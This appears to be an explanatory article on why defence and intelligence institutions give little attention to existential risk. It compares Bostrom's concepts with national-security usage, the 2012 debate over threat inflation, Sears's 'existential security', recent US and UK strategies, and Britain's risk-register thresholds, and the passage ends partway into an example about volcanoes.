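# Why national security institutions give little attention to existential risk

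## National survival and human survival as two subjects

National security is the protection of a state, with its territory, population and institutions, against danger, above all from other states and armed groups. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Governments keep armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence services to provide national security. Existential risk has mostly been studied by a small academic field that formed in the early 2000s, much of it around the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the University of Oxford. The subjects overlap, since an event that ended humanity would also end every state. Yet defence and intelligence institutions have given most existential risks little attention, with nuclear war as the long-standing exception and artificial intelligence as a recent, partial one. Proposed explanations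 include the mandates of these institutions, their methods of assessing risk, the rivalry between great powers and the habits of the research field itself. Another part of the explanation is that the two communities mean different things by the word "existential".

### What a security policy protects

States have long tried to prevent attacks on their homeland, manage threats abroad and mobilise resources for their own protection. The idea of grouping these activities under one name, "national security", is modern, as a defence blogger observed in *Addendum* (2012), a post from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The US Congress built the phrase into the structure of government with the National Security Act of 1947, which created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency.

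Scholars of international relations call the thing a security policy exists to protect its "referent object." In national security, this is the state. The dangers that matter depend on the referent object. A drought that kills thousands of villagers in a remote province may not threaten their state, and for some populations the main danger is their own government's police.

"Human security" means the security of individual people. The United Nations Development Programme popularised the term in its 1994 Human Development Report, as an alternative to a concept of security that critics found too centred on the state. Other analysts have complained that human security is too vague to define, let alone to turn into policy. The CNAS blogger, who wrote mainly about defence and professed little interest in human security, conceded that it has more bearing on existential risk than national security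 does. However, neither concept quite fits existential risk. Human security concerns people alive today, while existential risk concerns humanity as a whole, including future generations. The political scientist Nathan Sears later proposed "existential security" as a framework aimed at humanity's survival.

The term "securitisation" describes how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter. In the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other members of the "Copenhagen School" developed in the 1990s, a speaker with some authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", meaning the thing to be protected. If the audience accepts the claim, it also accepts exceptional measures, such as emergency powers or secrecy, that it would refuse in ordinary politics. The theory leaves open whether the danger is real. A government can securitise migration on thin evidence,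 while a much larger hazard can stay outside security policy because nobody presents it as a threat.

### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the field its founding definition of an existential risk, as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (how many people a risk affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). An outcome is endurable if those who suffer it can recover or find ways to cope, however terrible it is, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects.

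| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Probability is a third dimension, which Bostrom treats as subjective. In his view, a risk exists if the best current evidence cannot exclude the outcome. By that standard, the first atomic test in 1945 carried an existential risk, because some people at the time feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have.

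*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential risks into four classes. Three of them depend on the idea of "technological maturity", the stage at which humanity's capabilities give it close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could feasibly attain. Bostrom defines extinction as premature if it comes before that stage.

- *Human extinction* is the premature end of humanity, by which Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life and any successors of the present species.
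- *Permanent stagnation* leaves humanity alive but short of technological maturity for good. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, level off on a plateau, or go through repeated cycles of collapse and recovery.
- *Flawed realisation* means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the value it could have achieved, with no feasible means of putting this right. Bostrom's example is a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness.
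- *Subsequent ruination* means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but Bostrom's other two classes of existential risk require a judgement about what makes a future good, which he acknowledges people will dispute. The concept is therefore awkward for a government department to adopt, because officials can estimate the chance of a collapse but have no agreed standard for judging whether a future has been wasted. Bostrom developed much of this thinking at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy that opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024.

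Bostrom emphasizes permanence because of the number of people who could live in the future. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the largest difference between peace and the 99% war. He held that the step from 99% to 100% is far worse, because it also prevents all future lives. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Valuing that reduction as highly as saving a hundred million people today assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. A person who rejects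 those assumptions can still regard extinction as a disaster, and Bostrom offers other grounds for doing so, including a duty to pass on what earlier generations built.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a wider category than existential risk. It covers events severe enough to harm or set back civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Authors set its lower boundary differently. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, in their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, put it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). Every existential risk that would strike the whole world is also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would leave humanity able to rebuild.

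Congress put both terms into American law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines "existential risk" as the potential for human extinction only, which excludes stagnation and flawed realisation. It defines "global catastrophic risk" as events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. The same provision has a third, combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", with a much lower threshold, which the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure would meet. American law elsewhere ties critical infrastructure to systems vital to the United States, so on a literal reading a purely national disaster could qualify.

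That reading is close to the usual meaning of "existential threat" in security discussions, which is a danger to the survival of a particular state or its way of life. A threat can fit this meaning without causing permanent loss to anyone outside that state.

### Three cases

Conquest by a foreign power is the standard example of an existential threat to a state. By Bostrom's standard it is usually a local risk, and a terminal one only if it brings something like genocide or permanent enslavement. Bostrom classes even a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable for humanity, because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable and that such a regime could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. The security usage is also ambiguous. Foster (2019), in *The Existential Threat of Existential Threat Rhetoric*, asked whose existence speakers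 have in mind and gave the example of Yugoslavia, which no longer exists as a country, although Bosnia-Herzegovina, Croatia, Serbia and its other successors do. Conquest would become an existential risk for humanity if the victor came to rule the whole world and nobody could ever remove it. Bostrom's stagnation scenarios include a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, some eighty times the threshold that Bostrom and Ćirković set for a global catastrophe. It would probably not be an existential risk. More than seven billion people would survive, along with their libraries, farmland and factories, and Bostrom expects that people would rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation unless something specific prevented it. Such a pandemic would not fit easily under national security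 either. If the deaths fell evenly, the United States would lose more than 30 million people, many times its dead in all its wars, but there would be no enemy to deter and the state would probably endure. CNAS's *Nukes and Credit Default Swaps* (2012), the post to which *Addendum* was a sequel, counted contagious disease as one of only two current problems that could reach individual Americans as directly as Soviet missiles once could, the other being the financial crisis. Yet it assigned the prevention of outbreaks to health policy rather than to the Pentagon or the FBI.

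Only a full nuclear exchange between major powers clearly concerns both national and human survival. It would destroy the states that fought it, and Bostrom wrote that the effects of an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been lasting enough to count as global and terminal. He argued that the effects on the climate are poorly understood, that civilisation might collapse, and that nobody can say whether survivors living in stone-age conditions would be any hardier than other animal species. He did not consider a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, an existential risk, although it could be terminal for the cities it hit. Scholars also disagree about whether "limited" nuclear wars would be global catastrophes, a less severe category, and *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* treats the question as open.

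Defence planners and existential risk researchers also agree less about nuclear war than they seem to. For a defence planner, the state is lost whether the war kills 99% of the world's people or all of them, and the whole task is to prevent the war. Bostrom and Parfit think most of what is at stake depends on whether the last 1% survive. Researchers who share this view will want to know whether survivors could grow food without sunlight and restart industry, but studying those questions contributes little to deterrence.

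### The CNAS post of June 2012

The *Addendum* of 21 June 2012 compared these two ways of thinking from within the defence community, in what the blogger called a thought experiment. In American security debate, an "existential threat" means a threat to national survival, whereas Bostrom's existential risks concern humanity. The blogger doubted that this distinction was entirely firm, since some of Bostrom's risks could also destroy the United States. The blogger's earlier post that day had not made the distinction. It said that terrorism posed no "existential risk", plainly meaning a risk to the country.

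The blogger's main criticism was that security policy discussions in Washington are ostensibly about preventing existential risk but contain almost nothing on the considerations that occupy Bostrom. For example, even an asteroid impact that would cause large-scale damage without ending humanity barely received discussion, much less analysis or money. Quoting an older post, the blogger asked how many foreign policy specialists ever leaf through *The Astrophysical Journal*. Washington had argued for years about counterinsurgency, with rival schools and a well-known dissenter, the army officer Gian Gentile, but had no comparable debate over whether to deflect an asteroid with an interceptor or a solar sail.

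That older post offered a mild explanation, that countless natural and social forces shape people's lives and even the most widely read specialists ignore nearly all of them. The example is also limited, because the blogger mentions NASA's thinking about asteroid defence. A civilian agency was already working on the problem, although security professionals showed no interest in it.

The blogger did not ask for a radical transformation of national security policy, for two reasons. First, a typical administration already struggles to keep its security policy "valid for one year", and Bostrom's time frame extends to a billion years. Second, the blogger expected that solutions to some existential problems would probably emerge without central planning, and cited the Industrial Revolution, which no government planned and which freed humanity from the Malthusian trap, the tendency of population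 growth to consume every gain in production.

The practical reason is hard to dispute as a description of how governments work, but the historical reason is weaker. Industrial growth came through long trial and error, and Bostrom argues that this method fails for existential risks because an existential catastrophe leaves no opportunity to learn from it. He also expects most of the danger to come from new technology, which unplanned growth produces. The blogger concluded that whether Washington's rhetoric should match the concerns of Bostrom and his colleagues was too large a question for a blog post.

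The post ended by criticizing officials and commentators for describing the internet and global insurgency as worse dangers than the Soviet Union's nuclear-armed bombers, submarines and missiles had been. The blogger found this absurd, and wrote that people who claimed the world had become more dangerous over the previous twenty years should explain their criteria, as Bostrom had done with scope, severity and probability. The complaint is fair, though the blogger's earlier post that day had stated that 90% of threats are not existential without showing where the figure came from. Both posts record one writer's impression of a professional community, with no count of budgets, hearings or staff. They are valuable because an insider described the mismatch clearly.

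### The dispute over threat inflation

On 15 February 2012 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a congressional committee that this was the most dangerous time in his lifetime. Asked to elaborate two weeks later, he cited terrorists and "super-empowered individuals" who had acquired capabilities that only states once had. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations and Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation disagreed in *Clear and Present Safety*, an essay in the March/April issue of *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the United States faced "no plausible existential threats" and no near-term rival for its global position, and that officials and experts habitually exaggerated foreign dangers.

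In *U.S. Foreign Policy and Inflated Threats*, Zenko answered Dempsey by comparing current dangers with past ones. No terrorist group was known to have a nuclear weapon or the material for one. In the early 1990s, more than 30,000 nuclear weapons were poorly secured at over two hundred sites in the former Soviet Union. Two decades of American-funded work had since removed or secured much of the material. In June, after Senator Lindsey Graham called Iran an existential threat, Zenko added in *Washington's Chronic Threat Inflation* that terrorists had killed 13,288 people in 2011, of whom 17 were private American citizens.

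Some of those who disagreed measured danger differently. Lerman (2012), in *Threats From Cyber to Terror Supplant Cold War's Dangers*, reported on a conference of lawmakers, analysts and officers held the same day as the CNAS posts. Participants conceded that the world might be safer than at the height of the Cold War, but they worried that cyber attacks and terrorist plots are harder to detect and trace than a Soviet missile test. Their concern was how hard these threats are to manage, which is separate from how many people they could kill.

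*Foreign Affairs* continued the argument that summer with an exchange between Miller, Zenko and Cohen (2012), *National Insecurity*. Paul Miller, who taught at the National Defense University and had served on the National Security Council staff, objected in his side of the exchange, *Be Afraid*, that Zenko and Cohen had set the threshold for a threat far too high. By their standard, he argued, neither the outbreak of the First World War nor the German invasion of Poland in 1939 would have counted as a threat to the United States. American strategists had understood that their country depended on a wider international order and that a threat to that order threatened them too. He named nuclear-armed autocracies, failed states and a global Islamist insurgency as present equivalents. The Working Group on State Security and Transnational Threats, part of a Princeton project on national security,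 had likewise moved its test away from existential threat to the state and towards "extraordinary damage to the nation".

Zenko and Cohen replied that Miller's list of worst cases illustrated the habit they had criticised. They agreed that it would be irresponsible to wait until a danger threatens the country's existence, but said their real disagreement with him was over which tools to use, since they wanted the armed forces to play a smaller part in foreign policy. Later events supported Miller on one point. He had warned that Russia threatened the territorial integrity of Europe, and Zenko and Cohen had dismissed the warning by pointing to NATO's strength. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, which is outside NATO, in 2014 and launched a full invasion of the country in 2022.

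Both sides were arguing about the safety of the United States. A contemporary critic at the blog emptywheel faulted Zenko and Cohen for overlooking climate change, and neither they nor Miller asked what might end humanity. Russia still had a large nuclear arsenal in 2012, but Zenko and Cohen claimed that no plausible existential threat existed because they judged its use too unlikely. Under Bostrom's definition, by contrast, a risk remains as long as nobody can rule out the outcome. Zenko's count of terrorism deaths works well for attacks that happen every year, but a similar count for nuclear war or asteroid strikes would be zero in every recent year, so it would be a poor measure of either risk.

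Bostrom shares some of the concern about exaggeration. He warns that people could exploit speculative talk of catastrophe to justify aggression, costly and oppressive security bureaucracies, or limits on civil liberties. Loose use of the term "existential threat" has continued. In 2019 Foster, a professor at the National Defense University, collected examples. John Bolton, then national security adviser, had called the national debt an existential threat to society, and General John Kelly had said the same of undocumented immigration while he led the US military command for Latin America. Foster also listed the entrepreneur Elon Musk's warning about artificial intelligence, which Foster took to concern humanity as a whole. He dismissed both Kelly's claim and Musk's as "ludicrous" without examining the reasons for either.

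## What counts as a security threat, and who is responsible for it

Defence and intelligence institutions usually take up a danger when it threatens the state, comes from an adversary, and already falls within some agency's job. The adversary is more a preference than a requirement, since armed forces also help after floods and earthquakes. Governments apply these conditions out of habits that change over time. Daase (2010), in *National, Societal, and Human Security*, traced how the concept of security widened over roughly fifty years, both in what it protects and in the issues it covers. In the United States, what counts as a national security threat has also become a partisan matter. New America's *The Meaning of Security* found that the country has developed no durable consensus on the question since the Cold War, and that public views shift with cues from political leaders.

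### Threats and risks

Existential risks endanger every state, so they seem to meet the first condition easily. In practice, however, security institutions look for dangers that directly threaten their own state, and many existential risks would harm it only indirectly.

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) defines a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as the conditions that make harm possible later. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) adds that a threat is "looming", which gives security policy its urgency, whereas a risk can be uncertain and distant. For example, a hostile state with a stock of engineered viruses is a threat, while the spread of cheap equipment for building viruses is a risk, because the equipment harms nobody until someone misuses it or has an accident.

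Corry distinguishes threats from risks by the kind of cause, not by probability. A surprise nuclear attack may be very unlikely and still count as a threat. Because the causes differ, governments respond to a threat by deterring or defeating its source, and to a risk with long-term precaution, such as safety rules, monitoring and reserves. Corry calls presenting an issue as a risk "riskification", and he regards it as separate from securitisation, with its own advantages and dangers.

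Corry distinguishes threats from risks, but existential risk researchers use "risk" for both. Nuclear war fits both of Corry's definitions. Russian missiles aimed at American cities are a threat to the United States, and defence planners have worked on that threat for decades. Large arsenals that a false alarm could set off are a risk, which would remain even if relations between the two governments improved.

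The second condition excludes more. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, describes national security as security "against" a threatening "other". Its main instrument is deterrence, which cannot work against a supervolcano or an accident in a country's own laboratory because there is no one to deter. Climate change fits poorly for another reason. *A New Vision of National Security*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that for countries that have burned large amounts of fossil fuel, the threat is to a significant degree "self-generated".

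The United States built its intelligence agencies mainly to watch the Soviet Union, assess its forces and look for signs of attack. Rovner (2021) writes in *Think Small* that the agencies turned to terrorism and to supporting military operations after the Cold War. Most existential risks fall across several departments. For example, an engineered pandemic would concern health, research and defence officials, and each group could reasonably regard the worst case as somebody else's responsibility.

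### Sears's existential security

In *Existential Security*, Nathan Sears (2020) wanted to keep the concept of security but change what it protects. He argued that man-made dangers to civilisation belong under security because security has always meant protecting something from threats to its survival. He found that the two existing frameworks, national security and human security, have serious limits for addressing these dangers. The last column of the table below follows Sears's elements of existential security, and the other two describe how the older terms are commonly used.

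| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Individual people | Humankind |
| Main threats | Hostile states and armed groups | Poverty, hunger, disease, violence and repression | Man-made dangers that could cause civilisational collapse or extinction |
| Means | Military force, deterrence and alliances | Development, public services and legal rights | Comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience |
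| Actors | The state's own forces and agencies | Governments, international bodies and aid organisations | Nation states and global political institutions |
| Timeframe | Mostly the next few years | The lives of people now living | Across generations |

The greatest practical difference is in the means. Under deterrence, a state can make itself safer by building more weapons, as long as its rival stays afraid. Under mutual restraint, rivals limit what each can destroy, and resilience gives people a chance of surviving if restraint fails. A new missile might therefore improve one country's national security while increasing the danger to everyone. This helps explain why Sears thought applying the national security framework could make existential threats worse. In another paper, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that war, military force and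 the balance of power no longer suit a world in which human action could destroy humanity. In his dissertation, he blamed great-power rivalry for states' failure to act on humanity's behalf.

Sears's framework leaves asteroids and volcanic eruptions outside its principal concerns because it covers dangers "that have their origins in human agency". Sears also calls all of these dangers threats, and Hobson and Corry object that this glosses over the difference between threats and risks. They argue that security measures could spread without limit if governments applied them to every condition that might one day permit a catastrophe. They also worry that powerful states would pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

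Sears kept nation states among the main actors, so his proposal depends on the institutions whose priorities it challenges. Lewis-Jones accepts this dependence and argues that existential security will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national interest. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield drew a similar lesson from Sears's work, writing in a tribute, *Nathan Sears* (2023), that "national survival requires humanity's survival". The argument is logically sound, but it gives officials no reason to prioritize preventing extinction over the many smaller dangers that would also harm the state.

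### Dangers to humanity in current strategies

The latest American and British strategies cover more than hostile states, although they usually present a global danger as harm to the nation. If institutions applied the three conditions strictly, their published strategies would list almost only hostile states.

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) puts "the continued survival and safety of the United States" first. It describes the nation-state as the world's fundamental political unit and says the United States should concern itself with other countries' affairs only when their activities "directly threaten our interests". It treats nuclear weapons as a threat to deter and intercept, using a modernised arsenal and a missile defence system called the Golden Dome. The White House also wants to stop regional conflicts before they grow into global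 wars, on the grounds that widespread conflict is bad for American interests, and it credits President Trump with calming disputes between nuclear-armed countries. The strategy presents artificial intelligence and biotechnology as fields in which American technology and standards should lead.

In one passage of the strategy, the White House looks beyond adversaries, asking for infrastructure that can withstand natural disasters and adding that "no adversary or danger should be able to hold America at risk." Read literally, that would cover an asteroid or a natural pandemic. But the strategy's definition of the national interest suggests a narrower reading, since the White House criticises earlier administrations for stretching the term until almost nothing fell outside it.

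The Pentagon, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, followed in January 2026 with its own strategy, the *2026 National Defense Strategy* (Department of War, 2026). Its account of the security environment has subsections on the homeland and hemisphere, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (McBrien, *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, 2026). The strategy commits the department to defending the homeland, deterring China, shifting more of the burden to allies and rebuilding the arms industry. It describes one global danger, a risk of "a third world war" facing the United States in January 2025 (quoted in Defence Industry Europe, *U.S. Department of War publishes National Defense Strategy 2026 framing military priorities*, 2026). The proposed remedy is American strength. Climate change does not feature as a growing threat, according to DW's *US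 defense plan focuses on homeland, limits help to allies* (2026).

The American intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. Its introduction, quoted in Liberty Nation News' *2026 annual threat assessment released* (2026), limits it to the "most direct, serious threats" to the United States, mainly over the next year. This is close to Corry's definition of a threat. The introduction leaves some room for other dangers by including cases where early attention "may help head off greater threats in the future". According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 2026 threat assessment* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that the assessment followed the order of the National Security Strategy, with threats to the homeland first and global risks afterwards. Artificial intelligence is a major theme of the assessment, and Defense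 One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) links it to combat and economic competition.

Britain's 2025 strategy has a wider scope. According to Rethinking Security's *UK National Security Strategy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of experts in London, it starts from great-power competition and the danger of confrontation, then extends to the resilience of food, energy, finance and supply chains. In January 2026 the British government went further with a national security assessment of biodiversity loss, which concluded that "every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse" and that, without much greater resilience, the country would probably be unable to maintain its food security. Its argument does not depend on an enemy, so it is the clearest exception to the second condition in any of these documents. Even so, it measures the damage by its effect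 on British food supplies and prosperity, and it came from the environment department.

The experts in London disagreed about how far the strategy itself had shifted. Some thought its analysis was still valid and wanted faster delivery. Others argued that its focus on Russia and military capability had drawn attention away from systemic risks. The summary urged ministers to "own" their assessments of ecosystems and food. A government can thus describe a global danger accurately in one document and give it little weight in the next.

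### Asteroid defence

An asteroid impact would meet the first condition but not the second. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) compares the impact of an object one to two kilometres wide to an explosion of about a million megatons. Such an impact would destroy agriculture around the world and directly kill a substantial fraction of humanity.

In the United States, responsibility for asteroid threats went to NASA, the civilian space agency. In 2005 Congress instructed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide. NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger to Earth, and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

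Asteroid risk was easy to assign to an agency for several reasons. NASA already had the astronomers, telescopes and spacecraft. The scientific data are public, and no foreign government has a reason to hide an asteroid. Astronomers can also list dangerous objects and calculate their paths years ahead. In 2022, for instance, they found 2022 AP7, which is 1.1 to 2.3 kilometres wide, and they do not expect it to cross Earth's orbit for centuries. None of these reasons applies to engineered pathogens. The research that makes them possible also produces medicines, many organisations carry it out, and no single agency has all the skills needed to control it.

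Security agencies could still have a role in asteroid defence, because a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could in principle push one towards it. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider whether an insider at a space agency or a future mining company might redirect a mission, and conclude that this would be extremely difficult. But vetting staff and protecting a mission against such a person would be ordinary security work.

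### Terrorism aimed at human extinction

Terrorists who want to destroy humanity meet the first two conditions and fall within the mandate of police and intelligence services, but they have lacked the means. Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism as violence by a group or individual outside government that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whether or not that was the intention. Their main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader hoped to provoke an apocalyptic war. The cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands.

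The paper identifies three beliefs that could lead a group to seek human extinction. Some groups think that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet; one group, RISE, planned to kill everyone except a small number who would repopulate the Earth. The third belief is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most. It could imply that ending all human life is a kindness, but no known violent group has adopted it. Among eight billion people, some individuals would almost certainly like to end the world, but the paper argues that a lone person would find this much harder than a group would, and few ideologies can unite a group behind extinction.

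Kallenborn and Ackerman then describe three ways in which terrorists could cause existential harm:

- *An existential attack* would use a weapon capable of killing on a global scale, or trick states into using theirs. An engineered pathogen is the only existing type of weapon that terrorists might plausibly make and release for this purpose themselves. They could not obtain enough nuclear weapons, but they might imitate a missile attack on a state's warning systems, or stage an attack and blame a rival government.
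- *An existential spoiler* would sabotage protection against some other danger, for example a mission to deflect an approaching asteroid. This might take little skill, but it would matter only if there were no time to try again.
- *Systemic harm* would be an unintended result of ordinary terrorism. A biological attack might lead governments to restrict research that would later have stopped a worse pandemic.

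They judge the overall likelihood to be extremely low in the near to medium term. That judgement is least settled for biology, because better tools reduce the skill needed to alter a microorganism and experts disagree about how much of the remaining difficulty will last.

Intelligence services can look for groups with apocalyptic beliefs and check whether they are acquiring dangerous materials, using much the same methods as they would for any other terrorists. But because terrorism is a familiar threat, it can also distort priorities. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 could draw attention and money towards counterterrorism and away from work such as planetary defence. The terrorists would then have raised existential risk without intending to.

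### The case for a narrow mandate

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University, is among those who defend the narrow focus of security agencies. He accepts that security may mean more than protection from armies, but does not think intelligence agencies should therefore reorganise themselves around climate change and pandemics. Their advantage over other sources of advice, he argues, is that they can obtain information foreign governments want to hide. Climate scientists and epidemiologists produce most of the knowledge about their subjects, and they publish it.

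An agency that entered these fields with the same public data as academic specialists would have no advantage over them. Rovner recalls that in the 1990s the CIA produced environmental analyses that duplicated the work of universities and the Environmental Protection Agency. Policymakers would waste time reading the same findings twice, or would quote the agency's version to win public arguments, which could draw intelligence into party politics. Either way, they would have less reason to trust the agency on other matters.

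Rovner expects damage inside the agencies too. Skills in stealing and interpreting secrets decline without use, and agencies cannot buy expertise in everything, even with a very large budget. Scientists would have little reason to join an intelligence service to do work they could do elsewhere. Cooperation can also hurt partners such as the World Health Organization, which depends on public trust and does not want a reputation for working with spies.

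The White House applies a similar principle to the whole of foreign policy: "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing." Giving some issues priority means giving others less. But even a short list is hard to keep to. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported a Stimson Center expert's criticism that the 2026 defence strategy ranks threats by importance, then implies that the United States can address the higher and lower ones at the same time.

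### Climate change as a test of the narrow mandate

Climate change prompted Rovner's essay. A week after taking office in 2021, President Biden put the climate crisis at the centre of national security policy and ordered an intelligence estimate of its implications. Rovner proposed instead asking the agencies only what scientists cannot find out. An American official preparing for talks with China might want to know what Xi Jinping privately thinks of American proposals, who influences him, and whether his advisers disagree. The answers could affect the negotiations, unlike another general report on rising temperatures. This supports a narrow mandate for intelligence work.

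In July 2022 William Burns, then director of the CIA, called climate change the "biggest existential threat" to the United States and China the biggest geopolitical challenge. He also noted that climate change does not fit the traditional definition of a national security threat. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Anne-Marie Slaughter observed that Burns was asked about climate change only at the end of a 45-minute interview, and that the week-long security conference had no panel on it. She added that he probably did not mean human extinction. Units at the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon dealt with conflicts that climate change might cause abroad, but Slaughter asked who was preparing for its direct effects on Americans.

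She responded to the explanation that an existential "risk" is not yet an existential "threat" by saying that floods, fires and shrinking reservoirs were already doing harm. She guessed that Biden and his advisers spent no more than a tenth of their time preparing for climate change. She proposed moving substantial funds from the military to agencies for domestic resilience and civil protection, and creating new security agencies for global threats.

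Much of this is compatible with Rovner's argument. The CIA could keep to foreign secrets while a civilian agency built flood defences with money taken from the defence budget. The disagreement is over whether "national security" should cover only threats from foreign adversaries. The label helps programmes win money and political attention, so if it is limited in this way, departments responsible for climate change must compete for funds without it. Leaving climate change out of a defence strategy does little harm if other parts of government are doing the work, but considerably more if they are not.

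A narrow mandate also allows some work on human survival. Belfield notes that the Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Finding such a programme is the task that Rovner assigns to intelligence agencies.

Rovner's division of labour works less well for dangers that are still taking shape. An article on "anticipatory intelligence" on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that agencies which wait for an issue to emerge before studying it will increasingly be too late. Climate change already has a large body of public science, and NASA works on asteroid defence. But a new danger may have no established field of research and involve no foreign secret. Rovner's rule then gives intelligence agencies no reason to examine it, and there may be no civilian department ready to take it on.

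## How time horizons and probability thresholds filter out extreme risks

The National Security Risk Assessment is Britain's main method of assessing national risks. Since 2019 it has compared hostile states and terrorists with accidents, diseases and natural hazards in a single exercise. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates other departments, runs the assessment and keeps it classified. The latest edition of the shorter public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. Its chart can show a volcanic eruption alongside a terrorist attack, but it leaves out the most extreme versions of these dangers because officials remove them at several stages of the assessment.

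### From twenty years to two

Britain used to run two risk assessments. One covered emergencies at home over the next five years. The other, which began in 2010, also covered dangers overseas and looked 20 years ahead. According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, this second assessment gave the greatest weight to risks that were more likely and would have the greatest impact.

The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) merged the two, which let officials compare malicious and non-malicious risks directly for the first time. The merger shortened the period assessed. The Cabinet Office's *Emergencies* (2019), a written answer to Parliament that September, described the new assessment as covering the next two years. The 20-year view remained in an annex of papers on future trends.

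For the 2022 assessment, officials lengthened the period to five years for non-malicious risks but kept it at two years for malicious ones, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains. Both periods still apply in 2026. They differ because malicious threats "can change much more quickly", according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

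### How a risk gets onto the list

The most detailed account of the selection process is a methodology paper disclosed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic. Departments keep registers of their own risks. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, used four broad criteria to choose from them:

- The scenario must be a civil emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or pose some other serious threat to national security.
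- There must generally be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain is vulnerable.
- It must be capable of causing considerable harm and be a major challenge to respond to.
- It should represent a type of risk, without repeating the consequences of a scenario already on the list.

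A department that wanted to add a risk had to set out its reasons and cite original sources. A steering group from across government then considered whether the scenario had unique consequences, whether it was much likelier than similar risks, and how adding it would affect planning. Risks that fell short went onto a list of "risks under review". The paper gives five possible reasons for leaving a risk out: too little impact to challenge central government, a chance below 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years, similarity to a likelier risk, a description too specific to assess, or a lack of evidence.

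The paper gives the numerical cut-off as both 1 in 100,000 and 0.00001%, which don't match. One in 100,000 is 0.001%, and 0.00001% is 1 in 10 million. The fraction is almost certainly the intended figure. It appears twice, and it equals 0.00001 as a decimal, so somebody probably added a percent sign without moving the decimal point.

The paper is also undated, but it probably belongs to the 2019 assessment, whose Annex A contained the full methodology. It describes its method as new and uses the two-year period that the government reported to Parliament in 2019. Its inquiry reference number comes immediately before that assessment's.

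Recent public descriptions keep the principle without giving a number. The 2023 methodology discounts "highly unlikely variations", and the 2026 guide excludes "highly unlikely extremes". An older explanation of the method, in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), excluded "highly implausible scenarios". The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) follows the same rule and discounts "extreme or implausible variations". None of these texts defines its phrase. "Highly unlikely" cannot have the meaning British intelligence analysts give it, a 5–25% chance, because the register contains many risks in that range.

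### A volcanic eruption, step by step

Volcanoes are an example of a hazard that passes the tests and appears in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025). Icelandic volcanoes concern British officials most, because they are close and an eruption could affect a lot of European air traffic.

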